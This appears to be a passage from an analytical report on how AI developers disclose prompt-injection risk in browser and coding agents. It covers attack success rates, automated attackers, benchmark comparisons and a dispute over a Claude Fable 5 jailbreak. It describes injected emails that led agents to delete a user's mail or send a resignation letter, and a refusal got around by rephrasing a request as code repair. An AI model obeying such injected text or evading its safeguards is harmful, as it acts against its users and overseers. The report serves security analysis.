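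The card contains much less about what testers found. Several unnamed security organisations tried prompt injections, and OpenAI withheld the details "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers". This justifies withholding working attacks, but it is a poor reason to omit how many attacks the testers found and how many OpenAI fixed. In the same card, OpenAI reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found seven universal jailbreaks for biological risks, all since patched. OpenAI also listed the biological risks that remained, but included no similar list for prompt injection.

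OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the plainest advice about the remaining risk on X. He called the agent "cutting edge and experimental" and advised against using it for high-stakes tasks or giving it much personal information, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI just launched its new ChatGPT Agent*. The magazine complained that OpenAI seemed content to let users find out for themselves how dangerous the agent was.

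### Claude for Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic began testing a browser extension that let Claude click buttons and fill in forms, starting with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* gives attack success rates with and without the new safeguards:

| Test | Before the new safeguards | After |
|---|---|---|
| 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
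| Four types of attack specific to browsers | 35.7% | 0% |

The attacks in the smaller test included invisible form fields and instructions in the title of a browser tab. The 0% result is encouraging, but Anthropic had designed defences specifically for these attacks, so it does not show how Claude would handle new ones.

In one successful attack, an email that appeared to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. After Anthropic added the safeguards, Claude recognised the email as phishing.

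Anthropic ran all these tests in an optional mode that lets Claude act mostly without asking permission. Users who kept the normal confirmations and read what they were approving probably faced less risk than the tests measured. Anthropic also blocked Claude from some types of sites, including financial services, and advised users to avoid sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information.

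Willison (2025) called Anthropic's published figure of 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such a product was a good idea. With the figure published, readers could accept Anthropic's measurement and still reject its decision to release the product. They could not use the figure to rank Anthropic against OpenAI, because the companies ran different tests and OpenAI's covered only the model.

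Anthropic wrote that it wanted the rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but set no threshold. It opened the extension to all Max subscribers on 24 November and to its other paid plans on 18 December, according to its *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025). Anthropic reported in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (2026) that no attack in a test first developed for the pilot had succeeded against its newer models.

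### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI launched Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025 and has since discontinued it. Its agent mode could act on sites where the user was logged in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) warns that web pages and emails may contain "hidden malicious instructions", but it never uses the term "prompt injection". It says that the agent could not download files or install extensions, and it recommends a logged-out mode that keeps the agent away from the user's accounts. It also says that the safeguards "will not stop every attack".

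In the post, OpenAI refers readers to the July system card for more detail and cites it for "thousands of hours of focused red-teaming", meaning tests in which people play the attacker. The card contains no such figure. It also covers a different product, ChatGPT agent, which used a remote browser and had no memory at launch. Atlas ran on the user's own computer and had ChatGPT's memory built in. OpenAI does not explain in the post whether agent mode could use that memory.

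On the day ChatGPT Atlas launched, Willison wrote that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully at all times. The next day, in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, Willison (2025) called the lack of detail about prompt injection his biggest complaint about the launch.

By then Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had posted a long statement on X. He named prompt injection, explained it in a sentence and called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He wrote that an attacker's aim could be as minor as influencing what the agent recommends to a shopper or as serious as stealing login details. He advised people to let the agent use their accounts only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, and said the agent would pause on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. Willison tested this on GitHub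 and an online bank, and Atlas seemed to keep working after he switched to another application.

Stuckey's statement was much better than the launch post. It came only a day later, so OpenAI could presumably have included the same information at launch. Fortune (2025) quoted the statement in an article about the browser's risks, but people who read only the launch post would have missed it. Neither the statement nor the launch post gave an attack success rate for Atlas.

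### OpenAI's automated attacker

On 22 December, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). It calls prompt injection "a new threat vector" for browser agents, on top of user error and ordinary software flaws. It compares prompt injection to online scams and concludes that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

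The post also describes how OpenAI had built a language model to look for attacks on Atlas:

1. The attacking model writes a possible injection, such as a malicious email.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would respond, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses this record to improve the injection, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version.
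4. OpenAI trains the attacking model by reinforcement learning, which rewards success, so it gets better at finding attacks.

Reinforcement learning suits this task because an attack may take many steps and its success may be clear only at the end. The attacking model is also an adaptive attacker, meaning it changes its approach based on how its target behaves. It has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning.

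OpenAI found that the model could lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one example, the attacker puts an email in the user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email and resigns on the user's behalf.

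OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, gave it to all Atlas users and strengthened the surrounding safeguards. It published an example after deploying a fix, which resembles coordinated disclosure, except that OpenAI was both finder and vendor. The post does not include a severity rating or show how often the attacks worked before and after the update, so readers have to trust OpenAI that the fix helped.

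OpenAI was more specific about an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* quotes part of the malicious text and the request that triggered it, and reports that the attack worked 50% of the time in testing. These details are more useful to other companies than a general warning, because the companies can try the same attack on their own products.

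### Who has to act on a warning

A launch document that names prompt injection gives users a term to look up and, if it includes good advice, a way to reduce the risk. Logged-out mode is the best example, because it keeps the agent out of accounts such as the user's email. OpenAI also advised users to give narrow instructions instead of asking the agent to review their emails and take "whatever action is needed". This advice is sensible, but OpenAI acknowledged that it only makes attacks harder.

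Launch documents give researchers a public record to cite. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an academic survey of agents, relies on OpenAI's system card to describe the product's safeguards. If OpenAI dismisses a researcher's report of data theft as a problem with model behaviour, the researcher can point out that the company's system card treats such theft as a risk of the product.

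But a company can use the same warning to reject a report, as Anthropic did with Rehberger's report about Claude controlling a computer. A more broadly worded warning lets a company reject more reports this way.

Warnings can also shift responsibility to users. In the Atlas launch post, OpenAI wrote that users "should weigh the tradeoffs" when deciding what information to give the agent. Users would need some idea of how often attacks work to do that, and OpenAI had not given them one for Atlas. Asking users to confirm actions helps when the harm is visible, as with a resignation letter, but much less when the agent hides private data in the address of a page that looks harmless. Users who have to watch every click also save little effort by using an agent.

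Stuckey compared prompt injection to computer viruses in the early 2000s and argued that everyone needed to learn to use agents responsibly. Willison called it an "unfair burden" to leave such security decisions to users. He replied that the average person never really learned to avoid viruses, and that phones have done better because they tightly restrict what software can do.

Willison has the stronger argument, although users can fairly bear some responsibility if they know the risk and can avoid it without giving up most of the product. Anthropic's preview came fairly close to meeting those conditions, with 1,000 volunteers, a published failure rate and a block on financial sites. OpenAI offered agent mode in Atlas to all its Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, many of whom had probably never heard of prompt injection, and its launch post did not use the term.

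### Why the companies published

OpenAI wrote that it shared the resignation example to help users and researchers understand these attacks and its defenses against them. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it publishes its progress to help customers make informed decisions about using its products and to encourage the industry to invest more in the problem.

There is little evidence for other plausible motives. A company might name a risk to protect itself if a customer later sues, but neither company's documents show this motive. Stuckey's statement came about a day after Willison asked for an explanation. Criticism may have prompted it, or OpenAI may have planned it anyway.

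Marketing is a more plausible motive, at least for Anthropic, which published its November figures with a new model that it said "sets a new standard" in resisting prompt injection. But marketing does not easily explain why Anthropic admitted in its August preview that about one attack in nine still worked, or why OpenAI published test results in which its new agent did worse than the old one.

### The figures for Claude Opus 4.5

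Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, the model in its November announcement, in the Chrome extension against an adaptive attacker. The attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

The original safeguards had roughly halved the attack success rate in the August test, but they made almost no difference here. The cause is uncertain because Anthropic had changed both the model and the attacks. Still, a defence that works against a fixed list of attacks may do much worse against an attacker that adapts. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

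The 1.4% is also a share of attempts, and an attacker needs only one to work. If the attacker used all 100 attempts in each environment, it succeeded 1.4 times per environment on average, which could mean it broke into a few environments many times or into most of them once.

Anthropic also published results from a separate test of Opus 4.5 that allowed repeated attempts. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, attackers with 100 attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others. Still, the single-attempt figure badly understates the danger from an attacker who can keep emailing the same person.

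## Published attack success rates, 2026

Anthropic published attack success rates in more detail in 2026. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, gives separate rates by surface, number of attempts and safeguards, according to VentureBeat. A surface is a setting in which someone can attack an agent, such as a browser, a coding tool or a connected email account.

The results depended heavily on the setting. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

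Those last two figures equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later cards use 14 test scenarios for this surface, so the figures are probably the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked. Both 0% and 78.6% are correct attack success rates for the same model, so readers need to know how the company measured a rate to interpret it.

### How Anthropic runs the tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, covers coding, computer use and browser use. In each scenario, the agent comes across an attacker's text while doing an ordinary task, and the tester checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

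Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a "false sense of security". It therefore relies on Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, to test coding and computer use. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and human ideas to improve its attacks.

In the coding test, Shade cannot adapt to the model it is attacking. Anthropic explained in September that Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new one. Training on the same scenarios still gives Shade an advantage.

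Anthropic argues that the tests favour the attacker overall, because real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch. That argument is fair for an agent that a company has built for itself, but anyone can subscribe to Claude Code and practise on their own account, so the victim may see only the attack that works.

Anthropic also measures two safeguards outside the model. Probes inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page or file, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. A separate classifier identifies dangerous actions and blocks them before the agent carries them out. A setting called auto mode combines the two, so an attack has to get past both.

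### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

According to the blog cozypet, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than the older Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against prompt injection.

In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards against misuse. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was roughly as resistant as Opus 4.8 to attacks on agents, and had the best result so far on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic also reported, based partly on a new benchmark, that Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

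The next table uses the July card to compare four models directly. It gives the share of attempts that succeeded without safeguards and, in brackets, the share of scenarios broken at least once. All four models were in "thinking" mode, in which they reason before acting.

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
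| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |

Opus 5 resisted attacks much better than Opus 4.8 in every setting, but no model was best in all of them. Mythos 5 resisted almost every attack in coding, but nearly a third succeeded against it in the browser, so the coding figures would have been little help to a company choosing a model for a browser agent. Sonnet 5 did best in both coding and the browser but was clearly behind Opus 5 in computer use.

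Thinking did not help consistently either. Without it, Opus 4.8 did much worse in coding (17.44%) but much better in the browser (17.8%).

### Working through the Opus 5 figures

In coding, Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, or 8,000 in total. About 45 succeeded, a rate of 0.56%. But the successes came from 13 scenarios, so Shade succeeded at least once in about a third of the 40 scenarios.

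If each attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts would break a given scenario about 67% of the time (1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰), and Shade would have broken about 27 scenarios. It broke half as many because its successes clustered, averaging more than three per broken scenario.

The computer-use rate is almost identical, at 0.54%, but all of the roughly 15 successful attacks came from one of the 14 scenarios. The two percentages don't show this difference from the coding tests, where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in many of the tasks.

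With probes on, the coding rate fell to 0.18% and the number of broken scenarios fell to four. Small differences between figures this low can be due to chance. In computer use without thinking, for example, the rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% when Anthropic turned the probes on, but this was one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

Professional testers wrote the attacks for the browser test, which allowed ten attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, while with auto mode none succeeded in the 129 scenarios. The Decoder reported that, according to Anthropic, Opus 5 was "nearly immune to prompt injections in its own software".

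The 0% result is good evidence that auto mode stops the attacks in the test, but it doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If attackers could break 2.3% of scenarios like these, a test of 129 scenarios would still have no failures about one time in twenty. New kinds of attack could succeed more often. In September Anthropic explained that testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, in a 110-scenario version of the test, and then reused them. If the same was true in July, nobody had designed those attacks to get past Opus 5 or auto mode.

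Anthropic also did not test a setup that many users had, with probes but without auto mode. It ran the browser test in Claude Cowork, one of its agent products, which always uses probes. The 3.70% rate is for a version of Cowork without probes, which nobody can use, and the 0% rate applies only to people who turn on auto mode.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

The July card compares Claude with ChatGPT and Gemini using Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, because Anthropic's tests of its own models cannot show how they compare. Gray Swan built the benchmark with several AI developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

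The attacks came from a competition in which people tried to make leading models do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. The benchmark has 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. The organisers removed duplicate entries and selected 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model.

This is a fixed set of attacks, so it has the weakness Anthropic warns about, but it has the advantage of testing every model against the same attacks. Gray Swan reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

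A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, succeeded 3.1% of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with about 38% (1 − 0.969¹⁵) if each attempt had the same independent chance of success.

The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. Its average success rate is 5%. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 54% of the time. But because nine of the scenarios never break, more attempts can't raise the share of scenarios broken above 10%.

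When successful attacks cluster in certain tasks, a customer's risk may be above or below the average depending on what their agent does, and the average does not show which. The average can also hide a single very effective attack. On 15 July veganmosfet (2026), in *[UPDATE] The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 and Gpt-5.6-Sol*, reported one that worked in five tests out of five on both models.

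Which figure a reader needs depends on the attack they are worried about:

| Question | Most useful figure | Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If an attacker targets thousands of agents once each, how many attacks will work? | Success rate for one attempt | 0.2% on the Gray Swan benchmark |
| How likely is someone with a few tries to succeed? | Success rate within 15 attempts | 2.0% on the Gray Swan benchmark |
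| Can someone who keeps trying break an agent that always does the same job? | Share of scenarios broken at least once | 13 of 40 in coding |
| How much protection does the finished product add? | Rates with and without safeguards | 0% and 3.70% in the browser |

The last row also matters to companies that build their own agents. Anthropic describes probes and auto mode as features of its products, so the figures without safeguards probably apply to developers who connect to Claude through Anthropic's API, unless they have added their own protections.

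### The same model in September

Anthropic's next card, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, came out in September and included new tests of Opus 5. Its coding results looked very different:

| Test of Opus 5 in coding, with thinking | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| September, same attacker | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
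| September, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The rise in the second row probably came from a different safeguard. Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its "blocking classifiers" on, which screen for dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. When the hacking classifier flags a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Opus 5. The classifier sent 57% of the Opus 5 requests to Opus 4.8, which is much easier to attack.

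If Opus 4.8 failed at its July rate of about 7%, those requests alone would have produced an overall rate of about 4%, which is more than enough to explain the increase. Sonnet 5's results also support this explanation, since none of its requests went to another model and its rate stayed at about 0.3%.

The effect on Fable 5.1 was even larger. Attacks on it succeeded 9.26% of the time, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A safeguard meant to stop people from using Claude for hacking had made customers more exposed to attacks. Anthropic wrote that it was working on how its classifiers interact. Until it fixes this, 9.26% is the relevant figure for customers, because their requests also go to Opus 4.8.

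The third row is more worrying because Gray Swan's new version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, broke all 40 scenarios. Some of the 90.93% may again have come from Opus 4.8, but Anthropic reports that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. With probes on, the new version still broke every scenario at least once.

The new attacker was far more effective even against Sonnet 5, which had resisted the old one best. Its success rate against Sonnet 5 with thinking rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. Fable 5.1 again did well on the requests it answered itself, with no successful attacks in 2,826 requests. But about 64% of its requests went to Opus 4.8, and its overall attack success rate was 56.87%.

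Anthropic calls the new attacker a useful stress test and says its conditions are far more generous than a real attacker would have. That is reasonable, since Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. An outsider who had never seen a company's setup could not expect to succeed nine times in ten.

But the old attacker had also trained on those scenarios, so most of the difference between the two comes from better attacks. The low rates in July partly reflected the old attacker's limits. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a figure that makes its earlier result look much weaker, and for adopting the harder test as its main coding benchmark.

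The September card also corrected an error. Gray Swan had found that Claude 5 models were able to think during tests labelled "without thinking". With thinking turned off, the attack success rate for Opus 5 in computer use was 3.57%, compared with the 0.39% in the July card.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate for Opus 5 within 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%. The benchmark now had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and the blocking classifiers were on. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate, at 1.0%. Most successful attacks on it occurred when it was operating a computer through the screen, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero with other tools.

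The browser results were steadier. Auto mode again stopped every attack on Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. One attack succeeded against Fable 5, after Opus 4.8 had taken over. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found they were all in low-severity scenarios. This check is useful because an ordinary success rate counts an attack that changes a harmless setting the same as one that empties a bank account.

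Unlike these benchmarks, a live bounty would let people attack the current model directly with whatever they could think of. Earlier Anthropic cards reported results from one. In July, the company was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 and promised to add the results to the card. The prompt injection section of its September card reported no bounty results.

These figures already describe older models. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model's system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, which is listed in the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

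### Comparing the vendors

The Gray Swan results from July are the best basis for comparing companies because all the models faced the same attacks. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's report on the card.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
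| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic had a large lead in resisting attacks. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Resistance also varied among models from the same company, with attackers more than twice as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Luna as against Sol. The difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 is too small to mean much.

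These results warrant caution. Anthropic chose to publish this benchmark, and Gray Swan also supplies the attacker for Anthropic's other tests. The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models ran as the public gets them, possibly with safeguards. That difference would tend to understate Anthropic's lead.

The choice of attacks could have the opposite effect. Models that people attacked in the competition usually do worse on the benchmark, because some of the attacks are tailored to them. Anthropic said in July that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was not directly comparable for this reason, and in September it left out all such models. Leaving them out probably does not remove the bias entirely, because a newer model might share weaknesses with a predecessor that people had attacked.

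I don't expect these problems to reverse an eightfold gap between Opus 5 and the best model from another company. By September, however, the gap had narrowed for some models. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had an attack success rate of 9.2% on the enlarged benchmark, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5. Most of the other companies' models had rates between 24% and 53%.

Figures from the companies' own tests are much harder to compare. OpenAI's 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent gave the share of attacks that the model resisted, for example 78% when an attacker tried to steal data already in the conversation. If every attack either succeeded or failed, the attack success rate was 22%. Comparing that with the 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol would not show how much progress OpenAI had made, because the two tests used different attacks and tasks, and the Gray Swan figure allows 15 attempts.

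Even one company's models become hard to compare when it changes its tests. Anthropic has retired Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Dropping it makes sense, since a benchmark that every new model passes can no longer show which is better, but it also ends a series of results that readers could have used to follow progress over several years.

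OpenAI had the same difficulty. *GPT-Red* (2026), published on 15 July, reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing against each other. It hopes to find flaws this way before a wide release, because human testing does not scale.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving toward testing with attackers that keep getting stronger. This should make the tests more realistic but makes the results harder to compare. If OpenAI tests GPT models with its own attacker and Anthropic tests Claude with Shade, a lower attack success rate might only mean that one company used a weaker attacker. A shared benchmark avoids this problem but goes out of date as companies train models to resist known attacks.

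Outside testers can help show how vulnerable a model is. PromptArmor, the security company that reported the Slack AI flaw, has published *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says that the benchmark has the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider, and that it is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor benefits from high rates, just as AI companies benefit from low ones. But if it is right about Gemini 4 Carbon, a customer who had seen only the other benchmarks might have thought the model could not be attacked.

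### Why a rate does not replace an advisory

Conventional software companies don't usually publish attack success rates. The maker of WinRAR, for example, does not estimate how often malicious archives will succeed. When a flaw has no complete fix, a published success rate is more useful than a company's promise that it takes security seriously.

A published attack success rate does not replace an advisory. The entry for CVE-2026-54316 in Claude Code lists the affected versions, so users can tell whether they need to update. They could not have worked that out from an attack success rate of 0.56% in coding.

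A rate can also leave out flaws outside the part of the product that the company tested. In the log-viewer example, a test of the bank's app would have recorded the attack as a failure, even though the passport number leaked through OpenAI's viewer.

A low average success rate does not make a particular report less serious. If a researcher finds an attack that works every time on one common task, the company's benchmark may show a rate below 1% because it covers many other tasks and attacks. When triaging the report, the company should look at how often that attack works and what it does.

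Customers can also miss new risks that are disclosed in system cards. Anthropic published the September results for Opus 5 in the card for Fable 5.1, which a company that had chosen Opus 5 for its coding agent in July had no obvious reason to read. The results showed that a stronger attacker could break every scenario. Anthropic could have sent Opus 5 customers a short notice with the new figures, the effect of the switch to Opus 4.8, and advice to turn on probes or auto mode where they were available.

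## The dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak, June and July 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for everyone, a day after Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards. The model stayed off for nearly three weeks, and the jailbreak report affected customers more than any published attack success rate had. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the researchers had found anything dangerous, and very few other people had seen the evidence.

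### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Because Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, it gave Fable 5 classifiers that block dangerous requests and send them to the less capable Opus 4.8.

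A hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak almost at once, posting screenshots of answers on subjects including hacking and explosives. The hacker credited a method that used several AI agents to prompt the model. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers, and that the others contained only general information from public sources. It also pointed out that talking a model out of a refusal does not disable the classifiers, which run separately. That distinction is sound, but outsiders had only the screenshots and Anthropic's statements as evidence.

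Amazon's researchers separately found that when Fable 5 refused to look for security problems in some code, they could get similar information by asking it to repair the code instead. Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" of the finding, according to Fortune (2026). GeekWire reported that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Politico gave a different account, in which the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's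 Fable* (2026).

On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those who lived in the US or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

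Nolan writes that the US government had never before used export controls to stop access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### The two sides' positions

That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, but that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. According to Anthropic, the model in a demonstration of the technique found a few minor flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could find without a jailbreak.

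Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading company could release a new model. It had said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible. The UK AI Security Institute had developed a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation for the model as the source for this.

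An administration official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved the release. A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government had not objected.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's side on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused, so the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks argued that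 a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic thought the flaw was too minor to justify taking the model down, and officials took that as a refusal to deal with the flaw. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. But Anthropic could not have trained and tested a new safeguard in 90 minutes, so by then it could comply only by withdrawing the model.

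The underlying disagreement between Anthropic and the government was about what to measure. Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what the researchers had obtained from the model, while the government worried about what else the safeguards were holding back. Officials told Axios that they did not see other companies' models as the same kind of threat because none had reached the level of Mythos.

The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish how they came to suspect this, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter when the two discussed the jailbreak.

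### Who had seen the evidence

Anthropic gave the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, founder of the consultancy Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. Moussouris helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and set up Microsoft's first bug bounty. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The researchers had tested the models on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. They reported no new flaws in real software, as Moussouris told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026). It took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts that tested them. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris concludes that this is ordinary defensive work, because defenders need to find a flaw,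 repair it and check the repair. She argues that a model that cannot help an attacker find flaws will also be worse at repairing them, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed".

Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that models like Mythos were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so the letter is better evidence about what other models could do than about what Amazon found.

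Officials had Amazon's report, and the government also ran its own tests, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Politico reported that officials felt they had "proof" of a national security concern.

Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's choice of reviewer had made relations worse. Her politics have no bearing on whether the code had known flaws. But a reviewer chosen by the vendor, however well qualified, cannot settle a dispute between the vendor and another party. She and the officials also may not have been judging the same document, since Anthropic said only that it believed the report it had was the basis for the order.

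Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), makes the finding look slightly more serious, because it reports that in one case the model wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic still described the work as routine and defensive. But under the rules for Fable 5 that it published in early July, developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which the classifiers should block, while finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk.

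### How much the technique gave an attacker

Anthropic tested the claim that Fable 5 had revealed something special. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Eight models, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but it does not show what the technique would have produced on harder code. The researchers used known and planted flaws, and a test that weaker models can pass does not show whether a stronger model would do more.

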